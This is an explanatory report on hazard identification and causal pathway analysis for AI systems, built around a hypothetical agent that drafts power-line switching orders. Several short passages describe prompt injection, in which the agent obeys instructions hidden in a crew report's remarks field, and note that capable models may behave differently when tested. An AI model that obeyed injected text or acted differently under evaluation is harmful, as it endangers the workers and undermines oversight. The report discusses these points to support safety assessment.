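# Hazard identification and causal pathway analysis in AI risk assessment

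## Hazards, pathways and harms: the two stages of an assessment

A risk assessment is an attempt to work out how a system could harm people before it does. For AI systems, as for chemical plants and aircraft, most of the analytical work falls into two stages. Hazard identification is the search for anything that could cause harm, and it produces a written list. Pathway analysis traces, step by step, how a hazard on that list could lead to an injury or a loss. Judging how likely that outcome is, and deciding whether to run the system at all, come afterwards.

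In a hypothetical example, the operator of an electricity network uses an AI agent (a language model that can call software tools) to draft switching orders. These are written sequences for opening and closing switches to cut power to a stretch of line for repair and restore it afterwards. A human dispatcher reads each draft on a screen and approves or rejects it. An automatic interlock can then block an approved order that would energise a stretch where a crew is working. The agent, the dispatcher's screen and the interlock all take the crews' positions from a single crew-location record. A crew can also earth the conductors locally, connecting them to the ground so that if somebody energises the line by mistake, the current has an easier path than through a worker's body. The harm to avoid is the electrocution of a worker.

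### Harm, hazard and risk

Many product-safety standards take their definitions from *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for standards writers published by the two main international standards bodies and usually cited as Guide 51. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. AI risk assessment needs a slightly broader definition that covers any injury, damage or loss that people want to avoid. The guide defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm.

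The voltage on the network is a hazard whether or not anybody is near it. A worker touching a conductor that a distant switch could energise is in a hazardous situation. Closing that switch is the hazardous event.

Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC divide the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. This division is useful because somebody can act on each part. The operator can change how often crews work on lines that a remote switch could energise. The dispatcher and the interlock make it less likely that a bad order reaches the switch. The local earth may save the worker even if a bad order gets through. All of these protections are barriers, which can stop a chain of events or limit its harm. Some are more independent than others. One wrong entry in the crew-location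 record could cause the agent, the dispatcher and the interlock to err together (a common cause), whereas the earth works whatever the record shows.

Specialists disagree about whether the wrong entry is itself a hazard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the ISO vocabulary, in which a hazard is a "risk source" with an inherent capacity to harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Poor data quality and unclear decision authority are also risk sources, but they are not hazards because they give rise to risk without being harmful in themselves. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, concedes that where the line falls is partly subjective. Practitioners of STPA, a method for finding unsafe interactions, use yet another definition. An analyst who used only the narrow sense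 would list "high voltage" for the switching system and learn nothing about the AI agent. From here on, this report therefore uses "hazard" in the broad sense, to mean a dangerous capability, a flaw or an unsafe condition.

Even in the broad sense, the name of a hazard can mislead. The international electrical vocabulary (Electropedia, *hazard*, 2013) allows people to name a hazard after its origin or after the harm they expect from it, as in "electric shock hazard". A name based on the expected harm identifies how a chain of events would end but not how it would begin.

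### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave risk analysis the form that it still mostly has. They argued that an analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

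$$R=\{(s_i,p_i,x_i)\},\qquad i=1,2,\dots,N$$

They illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the liner Queen Elizabeth, but the risk is great in the rowboat and small aboard the liner because the liner has better safeguards.

They also objected to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence, preferring probability *and* consequence. Suppose one scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one. Both give 0.001 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Multiplying loses this difference, which the set of triplets preserves. An analyst can plot the triplets by ordering the scenarios from least to most damaging and adding up the probabilities from the worst end. The resulting curve shows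 the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

One objection is that the list of scenarios can never be complete. Critics had already raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents, arguing that however careful the work, the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point, but noted that it applies equally to every alternative to building a reactor, since an analysis of each alternative would have the same gap. They then added a category called "other" for everything not on the list, and asked what probability to assign it. The available evidence always includes the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet, which is substantial evidence in an industry with decades of operation but weaker evidence for an AI agent that has been in use for a few months. The extra category accounts for the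 probability of unknown scenarios but doesn't help identify them.

To give the scenarios a starting point, Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommended writing down a very clear account of the "as planned" scenario, in which all goes well. For the switching system, the account might run like this. A crew reports its position and the record updates. The agent drafts an order that keeps the crew's stretch of line dead, the dispatcher approves it, and the interlock finds no conflict. The crew earths the line, does the repair, removes the earths and reports itself clear. A second order restores the power only after that report. An analyst can take each sentence of that account and ask what happens if it is false.

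### The order of the work

For the sequence of stages, most people turn to ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. It applies to any organisation and any sort of risk. Its process has five stages:

1. Scope, context and criteria. The organisation settles what the assessment covers and how much risk it is willing to take. For the switching system, somebody has to decide whether the crew-location record and the crews' own habits are inside the boundary or whether only the agent is.
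2. Identification, which means finding, recognising and describing the risks.
3. Analysis, which means understanding how each risk works and, where possible, how large it is.
4. Evaluation. The organisation compares the results with the criteria from the first stage and decides whether it has to do more.
5. Treatment, in which it chooses and carries out changes.

AI safety specialists tend to call the last stage mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues choose that word deliberately, because treatment in the ISO sense includes transferring or accepting a risk, and neither makes a worker safer. ISO also warns that the process is iterative in practice, although it is presented as sequential, and that treatments can introduce new risks. For example, installing the interlock is a mitigation, but if the interlock relies on the crew-location record, the operator has a new reason to worry about that record,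 and the analyst has to return to the second stage.

The two standards do not fit together perfectly. ISO define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad, so an unexpected profit counts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider this definition less relevant to advanced AI than the one in Guide 51. ISO 31000 is about an organisation managing its own affairs, and the people whom an AI system might injure are mostly outside the organisation that built it. The boundaries between stages move as well. In ISO 31000, identification comes before analysis; in Guide 51, "risk analysis" includes hazard identification. (ISO 31000 may change in any case: ISO confirmed it in 2023 and now list it as due for revision.)

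The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a similar sequence for the most capable general-purpose models. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they mitigate the risks and repeat the process from the first step.

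### Breadth, then causal detail

Hazard identification aims to list as many of the things that could cause harm as possible. An entry can be a single line, and the worst failure is to miss a hazard. Safety engineers record each hazard in a hazard log, with its possible causes and consequences and what the organisation decided to do about it. Pathway analysis explains in detail how a hazard could cause harm. A pathway is the ordered chain of events and conditions that leads from a hazard to a harm.

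Suppose the log for the switching system has the entry "crew-location record out of date". One pathway from it goes as follows:

1. A crew finishes work on stretch A and moves to stretch B, and its update never reaches the record.
2. The agent finds B empty in the record and drafts an order that energises it.
3. The dispatcher looks at a screen that also shows B empty, and approves the order.
4. The interlock checks the same record and lets the order through.
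5. The crew on B has not earthed the line.
6. The switch closes while a worker is touching the conductor.

The lost update is the initiating event, the first event in the pathway, after which harm follows unless something stops it. Writing out the pathway shows what the log entry did not, that the dispatcher's approval and the interlock add very little protection against this fault and nearly everything depends on step 5. The same two barriers are more useful against another hazard in the log, "agent puts the switching steps in the wrong order", because the record is correct. The dispatcher therefore has a fair chance of spotting the mistake, and the interlock has a good chance of blocking it. Someone had to look for this second hazard separately, because more detail about the lost update would not have put it on the list.

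The two questions are distinct, but teams often use one method to answer both. In a HAZOP (a hazard and operability study), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. "No update", for example, identifies a hazard, and when the team then asks about its causes and consequences, it begins to trace a pathway. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most identification methods produce information about sources, events, controls and consequences together, and that many extend into the later stages. They divide the stages in an unusual way, placing the more theoretical techniques for mapping out risks under identification and devoting most of "analysis" to test results, outside evidence and estimates. A HAZOP table with an empty "causes" column only lists hazards, so the name of a method is weak evidence of which question the team answered.

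### Why a capability is not yet a risk

With general-purpose models, much of the search for hazards concerns the model itself. A model's capabilities are what it can do, its propensities are what it tends to do, and its affordances are what its tools and access allow it to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the European code makes developers consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and affordances as well as capabilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, however, many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and cover affordances and the setting in which people use the model less systematically.

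In the switching system, the agent's ability to write a valid sequence is a capability. Any tendency to fill gaps in the record with guesses is a propensity. Its affordances allow it to draft orders but not to send them to the switches. If the operator gave it direct control of the switches, its scores on capability tests would stay the same, but the dispatcher would no longer be part of the pathway.

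This is the main reason for distinguishing capability from risk. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be expressed in units of harm and likelihood. In Chin's account of biological, chemical and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge also serves medical research. For the hazard to lead to the event, someone must want to cause the release, get useful help from the model and manage the rest of the work. A capability test covers at most part of this. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it provides part of one scenario, without the scenario's probability or a measure of its damage.

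Other industries set limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. This has a practical advantage, since a laboratory can measure a model's performance before release but can't observe how many deaths it causes per year. However, the safeguards are harder to justify because they aren't tied to a particular way people could be harmed.

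Capability thresholds also suit some hazards much better than others. Chin distinguishes cases where a model succeeds at something people don't want from cases where it fails at something they do want. The danger from the switching agent is almost entirely of the second kind, so a search for alarming capabilities would probably miss it.

### Threat models, risk models and scenarios

The terms used in risk assessment have long lacked agreed definitions. Kaplan recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author define the word and explain the definition. Kaplan also proposed, half in jest, that 50% of the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other 50% from people using different words with the same meaning.

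AI risk assessment has both problems. Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" only for pathways that involve an adversary who intends harm. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that AI alignment researchers use "threat model" for roughly what Guide 51 calls a hazardous event, which is one link in a chain and needs no adversary. Definitions of "risk model" also vary. Among those that Chin collects, one from finance describes a mathematical representation, usually with probability distributions, while the European code's describes a process for specifying pathways, with no mention of numbers. For Touzet and colleagues, risk modelling requires both the pathways and the estimates. "Scenario" is imprecise too. Kaplan and Garrick remarked that an entry such as "pipe break" is a whole category of breaks of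 different kinds and sizes.

From here on, "pathway" and "scenario" both mean the chain from hazard to harm, with or without an adversary. Pathway analysis identifies the steps in the chain, how they depend on one another and where something could break it. Assigning likelihoods and severities is a separate task called risk estimation.

Keeping estimation separate also answers a question that Feakins and colleagues raise. Some writers on AI safety count only catastrophes, with thresholds such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The question is whether a goal that a system's designers specified wrongly becomes a hazardous event only once the expected damage passes the threshold. In the usage adopted here, the wrong goal is a hazard from the start and belongs in the log. The analyst finds out later how bad it could get, by following the pathways that lead from it.

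## Drawing up the list of hazards

Every pathway in an assessment starts from an entry in the hazard log, so a hazard missing from the log is not analysed further. The UK Ministry of Defence has its safety engineers ask "What Hazards and Accidents might affect this system and how could they happen?" It suggests five ways to find out: a checklist, a review of past accidents, a study of how each function could fail, and two kinds of workshop. AI specialists have added red teaming and a few newer methods for general-purpose models.

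All of these methods work badly if nobody has described the system. Before looking for hazards, the team has to establish what the system includes, whom it could hurt and how people might misuse it.

### Boundary, people and misuse

A team can assess a model alone, or together with its tools, its users and the organisation that runs it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes the wider view, which covers tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that feeds a model information and acts on its output). In the case of the electricity network, a team that assessed only the language model would find that it sometimes puts steps in the wrong order. They would miss the lost crew update, because the model responds correctly to the record it receives.

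The boundary also has to cover the conditions of use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows from automated driving the operational design domain, a description of the specific conditions in which a system should behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. The description for the switching system might read "planned repairs on overhead lines, in normal weather, with no more than six crews out".

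However, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that people who have to argue that a system is safe may choose a context narrower than the one it will work in, and so leave out some of the risks. The two positions are compatible if the team also looks for hazards at the edge of the domain. Storms will happen, and during one somebody will want to use the agent for twenty crews, so "use outside the planned conditions" belongs in the log.

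The next step is to list the harms and the people exposed to them. For the switching system, these people include the line workers and also the customers, who are easier to forget and some of whom may depend on medical equipment at home. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to help them list everybody with a stake in a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Even for such a low-risk product, they arrived at 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses that these people could suffer, and 1,159 hazards that could lead to the losses. They then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising the level of detail.

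The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. Some of the results are useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have thought of the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Other results are generic, such as the lack of a central monitoring dashboard as a missing barrier, which could be written about most software. A long list is now cheap to produce, but this was one worked example in a position paper, and the number of entries doesn't show how good they are.

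Foreseeable misuse covers any use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from how people behave. Much of it involves no malice, as when a dispatcher at the end of a long shift approves drafts without reading them, or a crew leader reports a job finished ten minutes early to get the paperwork moving. It can also be malicious, as when an intruder types text into a crew report that the agent then treats as an instruction. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and methods for anticipating misuse of the most capable models remain immature, partly because what such a model can do depends on its prompts and the tools around it.

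A few rules hold whichever search method the team uses. In *Hazard identification* (2025), NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, tells operators to consider every operating mode and expected activity, and to remember that failures can combine even when the combination looks highly unlikely. Operators must also show that their workforce participated effectively. They should not discount a hazard just because a control measure exists or is planned. This last rule would have helped a team that left "agent energises an occupied line" off the list because the interlock would catch it. The interlock reads the same crew-location record as the agent, so an error in that record could cause both to fail.

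### Checklists and taxonomies

The quickest way to search for hazards is to go through an existing list. One of the largest for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers update as new lists appear. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted its entries from existing frameworks and taxonomies (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024), and by March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sorted the risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether humans or an AI system cause it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks into seven domains, such as "privacy & security" and "misinformation", with 24 subdomains.

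Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. Their results support this. The frameworks they collected covered an average of 8 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20, and only 7% mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems. A team that relies on one published framework will therefore probably miss most of the subdomains, even if it follows that framework carefully.

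The subdomains "lack of capability or robustness" and "overreliance and unsafe use" are helpful prompts for the switching system. The second might lead somebody to ask how carefully dispatchers read the drafts. But nothing in the taxonomy refers to a record of where repair crews are standing, so somebody who knows the operation has to supply that. Khlaaf made the same complaint about earlier collections of AI harms, which did not show how the harms apply to a particular system or how to find them.

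The entries also need sorting before they go into a log. The domain taxonomy mixes hazards, such as "AI system security vulnerabilities", with harms, such as "increased inequality". Jackson and colleagues note that many of the 1,725 entries overlap, so the number of separate hazards is smaller. The database has no information on likelihood, severity or how risks interact. Slattery and colleagues left out frameworks for single sectors and recommend that people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, use the specialised lists instead.

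### Workshops

A checklist can contain only hazards its compilers knew about, so safety engineers bring together people who know different parts of a system to talk through it. The least structured common form is the HAZID, short for hazard identification study. A facilitator takes the group through the system area by area with broad prompts such as "fire", "loss of power" or "human error", and someone records each hazard with its causes, consequences and existing protection. A HAZID suits an early design because it needs little detail, but it tends to miss hazards that depend on the details.

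Chemical engineers developed SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, as a faster alternative to HAZOP. As the UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes it, four to eight people discuss a whole system or subsystem, one category of question at a time. The categories include operating errors, measurement errors, utility failures and emergency operations. Within each category, the group first calls out as many "what if" questions as it can, and the recorder writes them down. Nobody tries to answer them yet, because answering too early interrupts the flow and leaves some questions unasked. When the group runs out of ideas, the leader turns to a prepared checklist for the category. For each question, the group then identifies the possible consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation.

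In the Ministry's example of a fuel transfer between two ships, someone asks what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. The tank could overflow and the only safeguard is the operator's training, so the group recommends an independent check of the destination tank before pumping starts. For the switching system, someone in a similar session might ask "What if the radio network is down and crews cannot report?" or "What if two dispatchers share a screen during a handover?"

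SWIFT is quick because the group does not go through every part of the system. This is also its main weakness, because the method depends entirely on what the participants know, and a reviewer looking for oversights afterwards has no formal structure to check against. The checklist can also narrow people's thinking. The Ministry wants the leader to withhold it during the brainstorm so that the group does not lean on it as a "cheat sheet", but elsewhere in the same guidance the leader sends it to everyone before the first session.

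### HAZOP on a switching order

HAZOP is slower and more thorough. The team divides the system into small parts, called nodes, and writes down what each part is supposed to do. It then combines a feature of the part with a guideword to produce a deviation, and asks what could cause it and what would follow. The guidewords are deliberately mechanical, so that the team has to consider deviations nobody would otherwise have raised.

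Suppose the node is a single switching order: "At 09:00, open switch 4 to cut power to stretch B, and keep it open until the crew reports clear." The team includes a line worker, who mentions something missing from the design documents. Before earthing a conductor, crews test it for voltage. Five guidewords might then produce these log entries:

| Entry | Guideword and deviation | Possible causes | Possible consequences | Existing barriers | Decision |
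|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | No: nobody opens switch 4 | The crew's request never reaches the agent; the dispatcher rejects the draft and nobody writes another | The crew arrives at a live line | Voltage test | Crews wait for the dispatcher's confirmation before they approach the line |
| H2 | More: the order also opens switch 5 | Out-of-date network map; the agent isolates a wider area than the job needs | Homes lose power, including those of people on medical equipment | Dispatcher | The screen lists the customers whom each order would cut off |
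| H3 | Reverse: the order closes switch 4, which is open after earlier work | The agent confuses "isolate" with "restore" | The line becomes live with the crew on it | Dispatcher and interlock (both rely on the crew-location record); local earth | Add a second source for crews' positions |
| H4 | Late: switch 4 opens at 09:40 | The draft waits in the dispatcher's queue | The crew starts on time, on a live line | Voltage test | As for H1; the screen flags orders close to their start time |
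| H5 | Other than: the order opens the switch for stretch D | Similar names; the agent fills a gap in the record with a guess | Stretch B stays live while the crew believes it is dead; customers on D lose power | Dispatcher; voltage test | Confirmation relies on a reading from the switch, not on the text of the order |

The "existing barriers" column lists the interlock in only one of its five rows. The interlock can block an order that would energise an occupied stretch, but the other four deviations involve no such order. They leave a line live or cut off the wrong customers. The voltage test appears in three rows, and the team learned of it only because a line worker was there.

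HAZOP also has gaps. It starts from what the design is supposed to do, so the team may overlook harm that comes from the design working as intended. For example, a dispatcher who has approved four hundred correct drafts will probably read the next one less carefully, even though none of those drafts involved a deviation. The team also considers one deviation at a time, so it has to look for combinations separately. What the team finds also depends on which nodes it chooses. To find the lost update itself, rather than its effects, the team would have to treat "crew updates its position" as a node and apply the guide word "no" to it.

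The traditional guidewords suit flows of liquid better than the output of a trained model. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a study funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds new ones such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and fills in a worksheet for a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Under "misinterpretation" of sensor input, the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, possibly because of glare, and could collide with something. Under "drift", its performance worsens as its surroundings change. Both words also apply to the switching agent, which could misread an abbreviation in a crew report, or whose examples could stay the same while the network changes over several months. Chambers calls the worksheet conceptual. It shows that engineers can fill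 one in for an AI system, but provides no evidence that the new words uncover hazards the old ones would miss.

Whatever the method, the log must let someone who was not in the room follow the reasoning. The columns above are close to those Chambers uses. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask for the key assumptions and why the assessor made them, the quality of the evidence, the known uncertainties, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. One critical assumption for H3 is that crews always earth the line. If they skip this on short jobs, the hazard is much more serious, and recording the assumption lets a later reader see why.

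### Failure modes of components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of the system. The analyst lists every component and its function, then the ways in which it could fail, and then the cause of each failure and its effect on the whole system. A version called FMECA adds a ranking by criticality. One common way of ranking is to score each failure for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), usually from 1 to 10, and multiply:

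$$\text{Risk priority number}=S\times O\times D$$

For the factory vehicle, Chambers scores a vision system that misreads its surroundings at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, contaminated training data at 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, and an attack on the sensors at 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. The attack is the most severe of the worksheet's four failures, but it ranks last. Kaplan and Garrick saw the same problem in multiplying probability by consequence, and these scores add a third factor. The scores can help a team decide which hazards to look at first, but a low score is a poor reason to drop a hazard from the log.

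Khlaaf's more basic objection is that hardware engineers developed FMEA for parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, such as a relay that wears out, whereas software fails systematically. A software flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a design change removes the flaw. FMEA also focuses on component defects, so it misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Khlaaf concludes that such techniques are unsuitable for AI systems and recommends system-level methods. Chambers thinks engineers can adapt the existing techniques by adding new failure modes.

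The switching system gives both of them some support. A careful analyst who wrote an FMEA row for the crew-location record, with the failure mode "shows an old position", would find the common cause that links the agent, the screen and the interlock. But suppose the record updates every five minutes, as specified, and a crew walks to the next stretch in three minutes. Every component has worked correctly, and no row in the table describes what went wrong.

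### Incidents, red teams and real use

A team can also learn from incident databases, which collect reports of harm that has already happened. These reports are a good corrective when a group dismisses something as far-fetched. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that the categories in an accident database can help a SWIFT leader write checklist questions.

The contents of such a database depend heavily on who reports. An AI incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and reports it. When a chatbot insults a customer, this can happen within minutes. But someone refused a loan by a biased model may never learn that a model made the decision, and an electricity company has reasons not to report a near miss. An analyst who finds no entries about switching agents has therefore learned very little. Incident counts are even less reliable, since they can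 rise because more goes wrong, more people use AI, or newspapers have become more interested. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) says that data on harm directly linked to AI is scarce in general. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, and the paper describes one analysis that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents.

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to see what happens. In an open-ended exercise, the testers follow whatever looks promising instead of working through a fixed set of cases. This can reveal hazards that people in a workshop would not think of, and it produces a demonstration that is hard to dispute. For instance, a tester might discover that the switching agent follows an instruction hidden in the "remarks" field of a crew report.

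Wisakanto and colleagues list several reasons not to rely on such testing alone. A failed attempt does not prove that the system lacks an ability, because the testers may not have drawn out everything it can do, and they usually cannot tell whether they have. The testing does not cover the possible threats systematically. More capable models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Assessors therefore have good reason to add an entry to the log when an attack succeeds, but only weak reason to delete an entry when one fails.

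Monitoring a system in real use covers conditions that nobody thought to test. The operator of the switching system could compare the crew-location record with the positions of the crews' vehicles every evening, or count the drafts that dispatchers approved within five seconds. Either check would reveal a hazard while it was still a near miss. Chambers concludes that AI hazards are subtle and often stay hidden until a potentially critical incident, and that reassessing at set intervals or after set triggers can miss risks that change over time. NOPSEMA wants operators to repeat the search for hazards at regular intervals, and also after a modification, after an accident or when a control measure proves deficient. A new version of an AI system's model should count as a modification. Because people are already exposed by the time monitoring begins, it suits hazards that give some warning but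 not those whose first sign is a death.

### Working through the aspects of a model

HAZOP requires a statement of what each part of a system should do, and FMEA requires a list of parts. A general-purpose model has neither, because its users decide what it is for and nobody can divide a neural network into components with separate functions. Wisakanto and colleagues developed aspect-oriented hazard analysis for this situation. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they want assessors to sample the possibilities systematically and avoid returning each time to the few hazards that everybody already discusses.

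They sort the characteristics of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

- Capabilities range from recognising patterns to planning.
- Domain knowledge is the system's expertise in particular fields, such as biology or human psychology.
- Affordances here include the system's inputs, configuration and surroundings, and any access that nobody meant to give it.
- Impact domains are the places where people would feel the effects, among them individuals, society and the biosphere.

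The four categories are the top level of a five-level taxonomy. The lower levels are aspect groups, individual aspects, clusters of related hazards, and single hazards. The top three levels are meant to cover the whole field. The bottom two contain only examples, so the assessor has to add hazards that fit the system being assessed. One source of these hazards is the catalogues of older fields. Wisakanto and colleagues take "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that computer attackers use, and adapt it to AI as deceptive messages that a model tailors to each victim. They file it in the domain knowledge category, under psychology and cognitive science. They let some categories overlap on purpose, because they would rather record a hazard twice than miss one that falls between two categories.

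The assessor then looks at each aspect in three ways.

The first is bottleneck analysis. The assessor picks one aspect, holds the others fixed, and imagines the chosen one at the highest level plausible for this system. The assessor then asks what new harm becomes possible and at what level it starts. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of estimating how much general reasoning ability a model would need for sophisticated manipulation of people. The same procedure works on impact domains, where the assessor imagines a more vulnerable society and asks what the existing model could do to it.

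The switching agent's affordance "can send messages" currently lets it send a draft to the dispatcher. After a future upgrade, the most it could plausibly have is a direct channel to the crews. It could then tell a crew that a line is dead before anyone has opened the switch. The upgrade would create a new way for someone to be killed, even though the agent's capabilities and its access to the switches would be unchanged.

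Assessors also have to consider both competence and incompetence hazards, which is much the same as Chin's distinction between unwanted success and failure at a wanted task. Wisakanto and colleagues think competence hazards are harder to find, because the usual measures, such as accuracy and robustness, detect failures. They also expect competence hazards to cause the larger harms. That may well be true of the most powerful models, but it is a judgement rather than a measured result, and it would mislead someone assessing AI in the electricity network.

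Combinations of a model's strengths and weaknesses deserve particular attention. Models tend to be very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. An agent that writes fluent, well-organised orders but cannot detect when its data is out of date is more dangerous than one with the same flaw that writes clumsily, because the dispatcher will trust it more.

The third technique is interaction analysis. The assessor takes the aspects in pairs and asks whether two together open up a new pathway, make an existing one worse or change its character. The work grows quickly. For *n* aspects, the number of pairs is

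$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With 50 aspects there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest drawing the groups of three from known or imagined threats rather than examining them all. Their example is a model with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system, where any two of these would be less worrying without the third.

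### Breadth and its price

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that this approach gives up some depth. They think an assessor can rarely both analyse a narrow threat very precisely and cover a wide range of threats, and they choose breadth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The argument has some force in hazard identification, because assessors can sharpen a vague entry during pathway analysis, but precision elsewhere can't make up for a missing one.

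Murray and colleagues, who also build models of AI risk, object that the result is a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". Their own method starts with a single area of risk, such as cyberattacks, divides it by attacker, target and method of attack, and then selects the most relevant combinations. This leaves few enough scenarios for experts to estimate the probability of every step, but anything outside the chosen area or the selected combinations receives no estimate.

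The two groups disagree partly because they want the list for different purposes. A log with a thousand one-line entries becomes a burden only when somebody has to trace a pathway from each of them. Wisakanto and colleagues allow for this by letting assessors choose between a shallow version that stops at aspect groups and a deeper one that covers individual aspects and their interactions. Within each aspect, assessors begin with the threats that seem most severe, judging by comparable cases and prominent threat models in the literature.

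That last step is the method's weak point. The method is meant to look beyond the hazards that everybody already discusses, but the assessor uses the literature on those hazards to decide which scenarios to develop. An unfamiliar hazard with no literature behind it could make it onto the list and then be discarded. An assessor can reduce the problem by keeping discarded entries in the log, with reasons, and following up a few at random.

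There is little evidence yet of how well the method performs. Wisakanto and colleagues report that expert reviewers liked it, particularly its attention to both competence and incompetence. The workbook that implements the method was still an early test version when they described it. They concede that assessors may fixate on the examples in the taxonomy, and that a deep assessment takes more time and expertise than many organisations have.

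### Choosing a combination

The methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine ones with different weaknesses. The effort should match what is at stake, as the UK Ministry of Defence advises. Even a good combination will miss some hazards.

For a narrow product with a known purpose, such as the switching agent, a SWIFT session is a good start. It covers the whole operation in a day or two, including the radio network, the shift handovers and the habits of the crews. The Ministry suggests a follow-up HAZOP for any section with severe consequences or complex controls. Here that would mean the switching orders and the crew-location updates, with some of the AI guidewords added. FMEA is worth doing for the interlock and the data feeds, which are components with definite functions. The team should consult the MIT subdomains and the incident databases only after drawing up its own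 list, to look for whole categories it overlooked. A short red-teaming exercise can then test what happens when someone puts hostile text in a crew report. Monitoring should start on the first day of operation.

The developer of a general-purpose model has no single operation to walk through. It can structure the search with a shallow aspect-oriented pass over the whole model and use the 24 subdomains as an independent check. It can then examine any worrying areas in more depth, using specialised catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK and red teams with expertise in the field. Monitoring matters more here than for a narrow product, because customers will find uses that the developer never considered. Those customers still need to search for hazards themselves. The developer of the language model inside the switching agent probably does not know that the crew-location record exists, and only the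 electricity company can run a HAZOP on it.

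## How complete a hazard list is, and how to check

People are poor at noticing what is missing from a hazard log, even when they read it carefully. Psychologists showed this in the 1970s with an experiment about cars that would not start. Safety engineers have since compared different teams' hazard lists for the same chemical plant and tested several search methods against records of real accidents. Depending on what they measured, a competent search misses between 5% and about 50% of the important scenarios.

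### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three researchers had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

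Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and a combined 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. A group whose tree left out those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other". They put 14% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

| Who saw the short tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share that belonged there |
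|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

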